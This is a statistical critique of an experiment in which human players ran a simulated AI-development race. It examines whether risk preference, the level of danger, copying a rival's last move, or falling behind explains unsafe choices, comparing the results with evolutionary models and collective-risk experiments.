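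### Why the race is an awkward test of risk preference

It is clear which gambles are riskier in the lottery task, but in the race a cautious person may have good reasons to choose Unsafe. Only a player who wins or ties faces a setback, so someone who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without danger. Suppose a player is two steps behind late in the race. To draw level, they would have to choose Unsafe in four rounds while the rival chooses Safe, gaining half a step each time. If they think this is unlikely, Unsafe still earns them an extra 1.4 units a round, and even a very cautious person should choose it.

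Choosing Safe can also be a gamble, because the result depends on the rival. In a nine-round race, a player who always chooses Safe earns 59 units if the rival does the same but only 5.4 if the rival always chooses Unsafe. If the player thinks these two kinds of rival are equally likely, always choosing Safe carries a 50% chance of finishing with 5.4 units. Many cautious people would prefer always choosing Unsafe, which, when the maximum risk is 10%, carries a 10% chance of finishing with nothing and a 90% chance of at least 68 units.

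For a player who is well ahead, though, Unsafe is the riskier option, since each Unsafe choice adds to the chance of losing a prize that the player is likely to win. Risk preference could therefore make people more likely to choose Unsafe in some situations and less likely in others, and the average correlation could be close to zero even if risk preference mattered in every situation. The published regressions do not test this, because they let the effect of the lottery choice vary with the maximum risk but not with race position.

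Personal attitudes to risk may also have little effect on choices when incentives are strong. Dohmen and Falk found that risk attitudes affected tournament entry among students for whom the decision was close, but not among the others. In the race, a first Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe is so profitable that both bold and cautious players have good reason to make it.

According to Fernández Domingos and Han, a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette found a similar result in experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Measured risk preferences were usually weak predictors of the strategies people chose, even though a player who cooperates risks being exploited by the other. This makes the null result in the race less surprising, but it may not be strong confirmation, because noisy measures could have weakened the relationship in those experiments too.

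Dohmen and Falk's findings are compatible with this. Their students could decline to compete and take a guaranteed 400 points, which is much like choosing Gamble 1. Fernández Domingos and Han put every participant into a race, where neither option leads to a guaranteed payment. Risk preference may therefore influence who enters a race more than how they behave in it. If so, a cautious manager might keep a company out of a dangerous race, but appointing one after the company has entered would do little to make its choices safer.

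## The level of danger as the explanation

If appointing cautious managers does little to reduce unsafe choices, a greater danger might reduce them more. A manager who knows that skipping one month of fire tests will almost certainly lead to a recall should run the tests, however much they like to gamble and whatever the rival firm is doing. Formal models of AI races likewise predict that developers will choose Safe once the danger exceeds a threshold, which the models can be used to calculate.

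### How much danger should be enough

Han and colleagues first looked at short races, where the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Two developers split the prize equally whether both always choose Safe or both always choose Unsafe, but the Unsafe pair finishes *s* times faster and so earns *s* times as much per round. Each Unsafe developer keeps those earnings with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the maximum risk. The pair is therefore better off choosing Safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, if *p* is above the threshold mentioned earlier, 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% when *s* is 1.5.

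A developer choosing alone also has to consider what the rival might do. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to be always Safe or always Unsafe. Safe earns half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. Unsafe earns the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one. Unsafe also earns its winnings *s* times faster, but has only a 1 − *p* chance of keeping them. In half-prizes, the two cases add up to 1 for Safe and 3*s*(1 − *p*) for Unsafe. Safe is therefore the better choice only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Game theorists call the strategy that does better in this comparison *risk-dominant*. In the model, it is also more likely to spread as developers copy each other.

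The middle zone between these two thresholds is called the *dilemma zone*, where private and common interests conflict. In the other two zones, developers choose what is best for the pair, which is Safe in the *compliance zone* above the dilemma zone and Unsafe in the *innovation zone* below it.

With the experiment's payoffs, the lower threshold is the 13% given earlier, and the same comparison against an uncertain rival gives an upper threshold of about 66%. On either set of figures, the 10% treatment falls in the innovation zone, the 60% treatment in the dilemma zone and the 90% treatment in the compliance zone. If the theory is right, the preregistered comparison between the 60% and 90% treatments should show a large difference.

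The time needed to win matters as much as the danger. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000 units and the whole market is worth 4 units a round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 units a round, and Unsafe developers take over at a maximum risk of 60%. If the race takes so many rounds that the market is worth more than the prize, Safe developers and those who open with Safe and then copy their rival take over at the same risk. In both cases, a copier loses the prize to an Unsafe rival. The prize is almost all it could have earned in a short race, but in a long one it still earns nearly as much from the market as its rival and, having lost, faces no setback.

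Developers in a long race can even be too careful. With the experiment's round payoffs and no regulator looking for unsafe behaviour, the model's formulas imply that copiers displace Unsafe developers once the maximum risk passes 25%, even though developers would earn more if they were all Unsafe as long as that risk is below 50%. The experiment is much closer to a short race, because its prize is worth about 11 units a round and a player can earn at most 2.4 units from the round itself.

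More competitors weaken the effect of danger because they raise the chance that at least one will choose Unsafe and win. In short races with many developers, the compliance zone disappears.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argued that punishing every unsafe choice helps in the dilemma zone but can do harm in the innovation zone, and that a regulator may not know in advance which zone a new technology is in. They proposed letting developers make binding promises to be safe and punishing only those who break them.

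### An evolutionary model of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar model for their own game, using the four strategies described earlier: Always Safe, Always Unsafe and the two copiers. They first calculated what each strategy earns on average against each of the four, which gives 16 figures for each level of risk. They used a formula for pairings in which neither player ever changes action, and averaged 10,000 simulated races for each pairing that includes a copier.

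The model then follows a population of players who each use one strategy. From time to time, a player compares their average earnings with someone else's and may switch to that person's strategy. The probability that a player using strategy B adopts strategy A is:

*1 ÷ (1 + exp[−β(earnings of A − earnings of B)])*

The *intensity of selection*, β, sets how strongly players respond to a difference in earnings. When β is 0, they ignore earnings and switch half the time. For the two values of β that matter here, the table shows the chance of switching to a strategy that earns more.

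| Extra earnings from the other strategy | β = 2 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 88% | 50% |
| 10 units | nearly 100% | 52% |
| 30 units | nearly 100% | 57% |
| 100 units | nearly 100% | 73% |

Players also pick a strategy at random with probability µ, the *mutation rate*. Without mutation, a strategy that disappeared could never return.

As these steps repeat, the population moves from one mix of strategies to another. With 100 players and four strategies, there are 176,851 possible mixes. In the long run, the share of time the population spends in each mix settles at a fixed value, and these shares together form the *stationary distribution*. To predict how often players choose Unsafe, the researchers average the rate of Unsafe play over all the mixes, weighting each mix by its share of time. Danger affects the prediction only through the 16 earnings figures.

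The main version of the model uses β = 2 and µ = 0.02, so players nearly always copy a more successful strategy. Always Unsafe is the most common strategy up to a maximum risk of about 20%. Between about 20% and 60%, the most common is the copier that opens with Unsafe, and above that it is the copier that opens with Safe. Unsafe play hardly changes at 20%, because copiers that open with Unsafe keep choosing it when they meet each other, but it falls almost to zero at about 60%.

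*Humans Are More Diverse* gives the predictions from a reconstruction of this model, which are very different from what people did:

| Maximum risk | Predicted Unsafe play | Observed Unsafe play, from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

### What people did at each level of risk

The preregistered prediction was that people would choose Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%. But the average rate of Unsafe play was 0.6 percentage points higher at 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points lower to 6 points higher. Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference between averages by the typical spread between individuals, is −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. The study was not designed to detect an effect of a few points, so people may still respond slightly to danger, but the results rule out the 96-point fall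 in the model.

At the average rate of Unsafe play, a winner would have faced a setback risk of about 6% in the 10% treatment, 33% in the 60% treatment and 51% in the 90% treatment. People therefore accepted a greater danger at 90% than at 60% for the same prize.

People chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, than at 60% or 90% (Cohen's *d* = 0.34 and 0.32). Both differences are just significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.049 for each), and slightly more clearly so when the first round is included. A figure caption in the paper states that Unsafe play was higher at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but the paper's table of averages shows that this is backwards.

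These tests treat every participant as independent, but the two players in a race respond to each other. Players who copy each other provide less information than independent players, so the tests probably overstate how certain the result is. The main regressions account for this by clustering by pair, and neither difference is significant in them. In the simplest regression, the log-odds coefficients relative to the 10% treatment are −0.183 for the 60% treatment and −0.245 for the 90% treatment, with standard errors of 0.210 and 0.183. For someone who chooses Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, these coefficients imply a rate of about 60% at a maximum risk of 60%, and 58% at 90%. The confidence interval for the 90% treatment runs from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with either a substantial effect of danger or none.

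Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that, after the first round, the history of the race and the players' positions explain choices better than the treatment does. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the treatment differences are not significant, because they are not significant even in the simplest regression, which leaves this history out. As with risk preference, the regressions that include the history could also understate a real effect of the treatment, since one player's caution may make the other more cautious.

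Danger may also affect Unsafe play in ways the average doesn't show. The most common rate of Unsafe play was lower in the 90% treatment, although the average was not. The winner's and loser's rates were more closely correlated at higher levels of risk. This could mean that pairs were settling into mutual caution or mutual recklessness, both of which can be stable at 60% and 90% risk if players stick to one action, but the researchers planned no test of this.

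The level of danger may therefore still matter. If higher risk did reduce unsafe choices, it did so between 10% and 60%, where the model predicts almost no change, rather than between 60% and 90%, where the model predicts a collapse. With only three levels of risk, the results cannot show where between 10% and 60% people became more careful, or whether the change was gradual.

### Differences between the samples

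The difference between the 10% treatment and the others may also come from the differences in timing and nationality described earlier. South Africans made up 69% of the sample in the 10% treatment, 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment.

In the simplest regression, South Africans chose Unsafe slightly more often than people from most other countries (coefficient 0.152, standard error 0.148). On that estimate, the difference in nationality would account for just under 2 points of the 8-percentage-point gap between the 10% and 60% treatments. At the upper end of the confidence interval, it would account for about 5. Nationality could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Nationality may also reflect things the regressions do not measure, such as how much a £2 prize is worth to someone.

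The treatments also lost different shares of their recruits (about 34% at 10% risk, 19% at 60% risk and 29% at 90% risk), so the remaining participants may have differed in patience or attention across treatments.

These differences matter less for the comparison between 60% and 90%. The 90% sample had more South Africans, which might have raised its rate of Unsafe play by a point or two. That could have hidden a small effect of danger, but not one as large as the model predicts.

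### How much the fitted model shows

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for settings that would fit the data better. With a mutation rate of 5%, the model best matched the typical rate of Unsafe play in each treatment at β = 0.01, which is 200 times weaker than in the main version. They interpret this to mean that real behaviour is noisy, and report that the fitted model reproduces the general pattern across treatments.

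In a model with no selection (β = 0), players would ignore danger and everything else that affects earnings, and all four strategies would be equally common on average. Each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped, so exactly half of all choices would be Unsafe at every level of risk. The observed averages are between 56% and 64%, only 6 to 14 points higher.

Even weak selection can have an effect, since small biases can build up over many decisions to copy. But adding noise to the main version pulls its predictions of 99% and 2% towards 50%, and so towards the data, whether or not the model is right about why people choose Unsafe. Much of the improvement in fit may come from this. The researchers also chose two settings to match three numbers, and added the fourth strategy after seeing how people played. The model can be made compatible with the results, but that is weak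 evidence that danger works in the way the model describes.

A better defence of the theory is that the model describes a population that learns over a long period by copying successful behaviour, whereas each participant played a single race and found out whether they had suffered a setback only after their last choice. Someone who loses everything in one race at 90% risk might be far more careful in the next. The experiment shows how newcomers respond to a stated danger, and experienced players could behave more as the model predicts.

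### Experiments in which a whole group bears the risk

People have responded more clearly to the probability of loss in games where the danger threatens a whole group. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues that the usual design comes from. Each person in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

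If everyone contributes a fair share of €20, each person keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. Reaching the group target therefore leaves each person better off on average only when the risk is above 50%. About half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but most groups in the whole experiment did not.

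Later studies kept the 90% risk and varied something else. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave some people more money than others, and *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) left some groups unsure when the game would end. They show that the design can be reused, but not how people respond to different levels of danger.

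*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer comparison with the race, using the same two levels of risk as the preregistered test, 60% and 90%. Its 286 participants in Spain played one round a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each person received 100 points a day, and each group had to contribute 300 points or its members risked losing the points they had kept. Some participants faced a 90% risk for 14 days and then a 60% risk, and the others faced the two risks in the opposite order.

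Groups reached the target 75% of the time when the risk was 90% and 48% of the time when it was 60%. Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment with 293 new people in June 2020. Their estimates of how often groups reached the target in each study are as follows:

| Year and order of risks | At 60% risk | At 90% risk |
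|---|---|---|
| 2018, 60% first | 49% | 67% |
| 2018, 90% first | 47% | 82% |
| 2020, 60% first | 62% | 81% |
| 2020, 90% first | 31% | 78% |

Groups did better at 90% in all four cases, by 18 to 47 percentage points. These experiments share a weakness with the race, because the two orders ran at different times in 2018. But the same people faced both levels of risk, so differences between samples cannot explain why each set did better at 90%.

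The effect was much smaller on individuals than on groups. In the 2018 experiment, people contributed an average of 52 points at 90% and 48 at 60%. The target required an average of 50, so a four-point difference was enough to turn many failures into successes. In the 2020 experiment, Vriens and colleagues found differences of only two or three points after adjusting for what people expected of others.

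This makes the contrast with the race less striking. Points contributed and the percentage of Unsafe choices are different measures, but a change of about four percentage points in the race would have been too small to detect reliably. A modest response to danger could explain both the null result for individual choices in the race and the large change in group success in the other game.

### Why private and shared risk may differ

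People may still respond more strongly to a shared danger, although purely self-interested people should respond less. In Han and colleagues' model, sharing the risk among the developers leaves the thresholds for a short race unchanged, so neither argument is a reason to expect more caution when the danger is shared.

Some of the response to shared risk may come from having a clear target. In the shared-risk game, a group that contributes 300 points removes the danger completely, and one person's contribution can decide whether the group succeeds. In the race, caution reduces the danger a little at a time, and no single choice makes the player safe. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, showed mathematically that the way risk falls as contributions rise can strongly affect whether people cooperate. In the experiments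 in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, a known danger threshold made cooperation almost certain, but cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the threshold was.

Players also compete in the race, whereas in the group game other people's caution protects everyone. When a rival is cautious in the race, a player can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice. A player who expects to lose, and so to face no setback, also has little reason to care whether the maximum risk is 60% or 90%.

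Social norms may matter too. Szekely and colleagues asked people how much they would contribute if most of their group contributed at least 50 points and thought that everyone should. The average answer was 52 points, compared with 34 if most of the group did neither. When participants could punish others at the end, their punishments were more than twice as heavy for people who had contributed less than 50 points as for those who had contributed 50. When the risk was 90%, people also agreed more closely about what others would and should do. A greater danger to the group seems to have strengthened the expectation that everyone would do their share.

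A player who chooses Unsafe in the race puts only their own earnings at risk, so raising the maximum risk gives the rival no new reason to disapprove. Real safety failures often harm other people, and Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this as a limitation of studying private risk. Developers might be more careful when a disaster would affect everyone, but the group experiments suggest this depends partly on whether they expect others to be careful too.

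## The rival's last move as the explanation

Players know what their rival did in the previous round when they choose again. In Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis, the rival's last action predicted a player's next choice more reliably than the maximum risk, the player's lottery choice or the player's own last action. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their rival did.

### Reasons to copy a rival

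Copying a rival's Unsafe move can be defensive. It does not win back the half step the player has lost, but it stops the gap from growing. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe earns about three times as much by then copying the rival as by staying Safe. Neither strategy carries any risk of a setback in this case, so even a player who hates gambling has a reason to copy.

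Choosing Unsafe in defence makes most sense if the rival is likely to choose Unsafe again. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to predict the other player's moves, and the predictions were generally accurate. A player who copies the rival's last move may therefore be acting on a reasonable forecast.

Some players may choose Unsafe to retaliate. An Unsafe choice lowers the rival's earnings for that round by 0.4 units, whatever the rival does, and makes the rival less certain to win the prize. Retaliating doesn't reduce the player's own earnings in that round, because Unsafe always pays more than Safe in the short term.

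Copying can also come from learning what is normal. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, an early version of their 2018 survey) pooled data from many experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their partner in the previous game had opened by cooperating. They seem to have changed their view of how others play. They were probably not rewarding or punishing the earlier move, because the new partner was usually a different person.

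These motives have different consequences outside the laboratory. A battery firm that skips fire tests to punish one rival has no reason to skip them when competing with another, but a firm that has learned that everybody skips them may keep doing so in its next race. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two motives because each participant met only one rival.

### Tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma

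Tit-for-Tat became famous as the most successful strategy in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Its reputation as a winner has since weakened. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, entered 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all conditions. But a strategy can be popular without being the best, and only whether people use it matters for the race.

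Researchers see people's choices but not their strategies, so a common method assumes that each person follows one strategy from a list, with occasional mistakes, and finds the mix of strategies that makes the observed choices most likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected estimates from five studies that used this method and added one that asked people for their strategies. In 15 of the 17 treatments, most people used one of three strategies: Tit-for-Tat, always defecting, or *Grim*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. The share using Tit-for-Tat ranged from 5% to 55%. The share using the version of Tit-for-Tat that opens with defection, like the copier that opens with Unsafe in the race, never exceeded 14%.

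Some researchers doubt that people reciprocate. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, found that a strategy called *Semi-Grim* summarised behaviour in four experiments well. Semi-Grim players cooperate after both players cooperated, defect after both defected, and otherwise choose at random. When only one player defects, they respond the same way whichever player it was, so they are not reacting to the partner's move in particular. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached a similar conclusion from 12 experiments, in which the people who cooperated played Semi-Grim and the rest mostly defected.

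Dal Bó and Fréchette replied that five simple, non-random strategies, including both versions of Tit-for-Tat, matched every choice in 84% of the cases they checked. Both sides may be partly right. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let people specify random strategies. Most did, but their strategies became less random over time and moved towards Tit-for-Tat, Grim and constant defection.

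In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had people play 100 rounds, either with the same partner throughout or with a new one each time. Some behaved much like Tit-for-Tat players, who copy their partner's last move, but they did not do so consistently, and people were mostly still learning during the first 25 rounds. The AI races averaged fewer than ten rounds, so any copying in them may be part of this early learning.

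At the end of Montero-Porras and colleagues' experiment, 80% of participants with a fixed partner said the other player's last action had influenced them, compared with 52% of those with changing partners. Fernández Domingos and Han asked their participants a similar question but did not report the answers.

### The main regressions

One version of the main regressions adds the player's last action, the rival's last action and the gap between them to the treatment and personal characteristics. The coefficient for an Unsafe move by the rival is 0.863 (standard error 0.123), so the odds of choosing Unsafe are about 2.4 times as high after the rival plays Unsafe as after the rival plays Safe (95% confidence interval about 1.9 to 3.0). A player who chooses Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one.

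This version is *additive*, so it assumes the rival's move has the same effect in every situation. The full version includes *interactions*, which let the effect of one circumstance depend on the others. Its coefficient for the rival's move is 0.640, or 0.607 if the regression also includes the player's first-round action.

The lower figures apply only when the player's own last action was Safe and the two players are about level, so they do not mean that the effect has shrunk. If the player also chose Unsafe, the interaction adds about 0.40. The coefficient is then about 1.04, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. The figure from the additive model is roughly an average of the two situations. The interaction is not quite statistically significant, so people may not copy the rival more readily after choosing Unsafe themselves.

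A player's own last action hardly matters in these regressions, with a coefficient of 0.022 in the additive version. This is unusual. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, for example, people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours rarely cooperated in the round after they defected, whatever their neighbours had done.

First-round choices cannot be a reaction to the rival. The odds of choosing Unsafe later were about 1.3 times as high for people who opened with it (coefficient 0.291, standard error 0.117). Once the regression includes the last moves and the gap, the coefficient falls to about 0.21 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that the opening reflects a lasting tendency or sends a signal to the rival. An Unsafe opening could also provoke an Unsafe reply, which provokes another.

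The rival's last move may be the best predictor in these regressions, but none of them predicts individual choices well. The *pseudo R²*, which measures how much better a regression fits than one with no predictors, is 0.006 without the last moves and the gap, 0.035 with them, and 0.040 in the fullest version. Pseudo R² values are usually lower than the R² of a linear regression, but Fernández Domingos and Han cite 0.2 to 0.4 as an excellent fit.

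### A classifier and four types of player

*Humans Are More Diverse* also tested the same human data with a *random forest*, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It predicted each choice from the second round on, using five things known beforehand. The rival's last action accounted for 48% of the predictive weight, the round number 20%, the gap 14%, the maximum risk 12% and the player's own last action 6%.

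These are shares of a small total, because the classifier was not much better than guessing. Its *AUC* was 0.62, which means that it would rate a random Unsafe choice as more likely to be Unsafe than a random Safe one about 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of choice, was 54%. The result supports the ranking of the predictors but gives little reason to think that the rival's last move controls what people do.

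The rival's last action can also receive a large share of the weight when neither player is copying the other. When the same researchers analysed races between copies of Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, that share was 43%. But the model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both players did the same thing because they faced the same risk, and the rival's last action only indicated which treatment they were in. This mistake is less likely with the human data, since people's choices varied so little with the maximum risk.

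*Humans Are More Diverse* also grouped the 341 people into four types based on how often they chose Unsafe, how they opened, how strongly they responded to the rival's moves and to the gap, and how much they repeated their own actions.

| Type | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Aggressive starters who reciprocate | 49.9% |
| Cautious starters | 39.0% |
| Reciprocal players who try to catch up | 5.6% |
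| Persisters, who tend to repeat themselves | 5.6% |

On this count, more than half of the participants belong to a type whose name mentions reciprocity, but the types are less distinct than their names suggest. The researchers set the number of groups to four, and the method would have produced four whether or not they existed. The groups' *silhouette scores*, which measure how distinct groups are, were between 0.24 and 0.32, where 1 means complete separation and values near 0 mean overlap. The two smallest types contain only about 19 people each. The other algorithm in the same paper, which did not require the number of groups to be set beforehand, found eleven.

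### A second regression with different results

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, designed to test risk preference, also includes the players' last actions. The effect of the rival's move is weaker here and just misses statistical significance (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). The player's own last action now has a strong negative effect (−0.620, p < 0.001), with the odds of choosing Unsafe falling by nearly half after a player has just chosen it. The paper's supplement mistakenly describes one's own last action as the most robust predictor in both analyses, although it has almost no effect in the main table.

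The 0.863 figure should be compared with 0.640, not 0.282, because the preregistered regression also has interactions. Averaged across players who last chose Safe and those who last chose Unsafe, the effect of the rival's last move is about 0.46 in the preregistered regression and 0.87 in the full main regression. About half of the effect therefore remains in the preregistered regression.

The difference is easier to see for an imaginary player who is level with the rival and chooses Unsafe half the time after both have chosen Safe. The two regressions imply these chances of choosing Unsafe next:

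| Previous round | Full main regression | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 50% | 50% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 65% | 57% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 46% | 35% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 70% | 49% |

The regressions differ most on the effect of both players choosing Unsafe. In the main regression, this makes another Unsafe choice much more likely, so recklessness could lead to more recklessness. In the preregistered regression, it has no effect on the next choice.

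In both columns, people are about 20 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe when only the rival has just done so than when only they have. A Semi-Grim player would respond to both situations the same way, so this pattern looks more like Tit-for-Tat. The paper gives no margin of error for this difference, but it is the evidence for reciprocity that depends least on the choice of regression.

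### Why last moves can mislead

The main regressions adjust the standard errors because choices within a pair are related. This changes the margin of error but not the coefficients. The preregistered regression instead gives each pair its own baseline, called a *random intercept*. These baselines vary a great deal. In a pair one standard deviation above the average, the odds of choosing Unsafe are about 2.2 times as high as in an average pair.

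Differences between pairs can look like copying even when no player reacts to the other. Imagine that in half of all pairs, both players choose Unsafe 70% of the time, and in the other half, both choose it 30% of the time. A rival who has just played Unsafe is more likely to belong to a 70% pair, so across all pairs, people choose Unsafe 58% of the time after an Unsafe move and 42% after a Safe one. The rival's Unsafe move therefore appears to multiply the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.9. A player's own last action is also related to the type of pair, so its coefficient would be too high as well. In the experiment, giving each pair its own baseline lowers both coefficients by similar amounts (0.36 for the rival's action and 0.45 for the player's own), as expected if pairs differ in this way.

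The smaller estimate is not necessarily the right one. The experiment matched people at random, so two partners had little in common at the start beyond the treatment and when they signed up. If they ended up behaving alike, much of the similarity probably came from the race. An early exchange of Unsafe moves, for example, might have influenced both players' choices in all the later rounds. The random intercept would treat the resulting similarity as a fixed feature of the pair and so remove some of the influence that the regression is meant to measure. The preregistered regression may therefore understate how much rivals affect each other over a whole race, even though the main regressions may overstate the effect of a single move.

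Lasting differences between individuals create another problem. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe and the other copies, so both choose Unsafe every time after the opening. In another pair, one player always chooses Safe and the other copies, so both choose Safe. A regression on these two pairs would show all four people copying perfectly, even though only two of them are responding to their rival.

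Dal Bó and Fréchette warn against inferring strategies from this kind of regression, partly because the partner's last action depends on what the player did the round before. A player who seems to respond to a rival's move may be facing a move that their own earlier choice prompted. People may also respond to events from more than one round ago. For example, someone playing Grim might choose Unsafe because of a move the rival made five rounds earlier.

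Adjusting for the gap can make it harder to separate a response to the rival from the player's own preference for Unsafe. Suppose two players are level after two rounds, and in the second round the rival chose Unsafe and the player chose Safe. They can only be level if the player chose Unsafe in the first round and the rival chose Safe. Among level players, a recent Unsafe move by the rival is therefore a sign of an earlier Unsafe move by the player. If some people prefer Unsafe, part of that preference will look like a response to the rival. Including the player's first-round action should reduce this problem, and it lowers the rival's coefficient only slightly, from 0.863 to 0.832 in the additive version. This suggests that the opening move introduces little bias, but it doesn't rule out bias from the player's moves between the opening and the previous round.

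The same difficulties make it hard to measure the effect of a player's own last action. If some people tend to be reckless and others careful, an Unsafe choice will tend to follow another Unsafe choice in the pooled data. If each person also tends to ease off after an Unsafe choice, the two patterns could cancel out and leave a coefficient near zero, as in the main table. Easing off would be sensible, since a player who has just moved ahead can lower their setback risk by returning to Safe. The preregistered regression does not separate the two patterns, because it gives a baseline to each pair and not to each person. Dal Bó and Fréchette's analysis of how cooperation changes from game to game accounts for each person's general tendency and links it to that person's first choice. A similar analysis of the race would be a useful check.

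Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their coefficients do not isolate the effect of one round's action on the next. A cleaner test would need scripted rivals, but the second-round data can partly substitute for one. The experiment pairs players at random, and both make their first choice before seeing anything of the other, so a rival's opening move should have little to do with the player's own character. If people whose rival opened with Unsafe chose Unsafe more often in the second round, the rival's opening probably caused it. The published regressions do not test this because they combine the second round with all the later ones. Even if the pattern appeared, the player could be responding to falling behind rather than to the move itself.

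## Being ahead or behind as the explanation

A player who answers a rival's Unsafe move with another may be reacting less to the move itself than to losing half a step to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han give this explanation in the title of their paper, which states that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The researchers argue that a trailing player is drawn to Unsafe because it is the only option that can close the gap. A leader would win if the race ended now, so another Unsafe choice benefits them less and adds to their risk of losing the prize, especially when the maximum risk is high. This does not require either player to enjoy gambling. The researchers call the mechanism fear of falling behind, and suggest that future experiments test whether lagging competitors can be protected from the incentive to take risks to catch up.

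Their first evidence is a chart of average Unsafe play, split by the gap and by both players' last actions. They report that players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. The regression results are less consistent.

### What the regressions show

The regressions include each player's lead in steps, which is negative for a player who is behind. If trailing players choose Unsafe more often, the coefficient on the lead should be negative. In the additive version it is slightly positive, at 0.106 (standard error 0.057, p below 0.1), and it falls to 0.065 (standard error 0.067) when the regression also includes the player's first-round action. On average across all situations, leaders were therefore no more careful than trailing players with the same recent history, and may have been slightly less careful.

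The negative result comes from the full version of the regression, in which the effect of the lead can vary with what both players did in the previous round. The coefficient on the lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), but this applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. It is −0.238 (p = 0.113) when the regression omits the first-round action, and −0.286 (p = 0.064) in the preregistered regression. The three estimates are similar in size, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. *Humans Are More Diverse* refitted the full version and obtained −0.295, which confirms the calculation but adds no new data.

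Golder, a political scientist who has written guidance on regressions with interactions, warns against reading such a coefficient as an overall effect. The effect of the lead after any other history is that coefficient plus the relevant interactions. After both players chose Unsafe, for example, the sum is −0.296 + 0.466 + 0.218 − 0.183, or about 0.21. The table gives this effect for all four histories, calculated from the published coefficients. A negative number means players choose Unsafe less often the further ahead they are.

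| Previous round | Full regression with first-round action | Full regression without it | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.17 | +0.21 | +0.06 |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.11 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

The pattern the title describes appears clearly only in the first row. In the last row, leaders choose Unsafe more often than trailing players in all three regressions.

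The paper gives no standard errors for these sums, so it is unclear which of the slopes in the lower three rows differ from zero. Readers cannot calculate the standard errors from the published table, because the uncertainty of a sum depends on how the errors in its parts are related. The paper does report a test for the interaction of 0.466 (p = 0.011), so there is better evidence that the effect of a lead depends on the player's own last action than that a lead makes people more careful.

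In the full regression with the first-round action, a half-step lead after two Safe choices multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.86. If a player would choose Unsafe 50% of the time when level, they would choose it about 46% of the time when half a step ahead and 54% when half a step behind. After two Unsafe choices, the same lead multiplies the odds by 1.11. The rival's last move has a much larger effect. When the player's own last choice was Safe, that effect (0.607) is as large as the effect of changing the gap by about two steps, which takes four Unsafe choices that the rival does not match.

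Two Safe choices in the same round are also fairly uncommon. People chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. If the two players' choices were unrelated, both would choose Safe in about 18% of rounds and both Unsafe in about 34%, though copying probably raises both figures. Weighted by how often each history would occur without copying, the four slopes average about +0.04, close to the 0.065 in the additive version.

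Fernández Domingos and Han state in their results that the negative coefficient applies after two Safe choices, but they drop this condition in the abstract and discussion. *Humans Are More Diverse* also omits the condition when it describes the human result as a negative association with race position.

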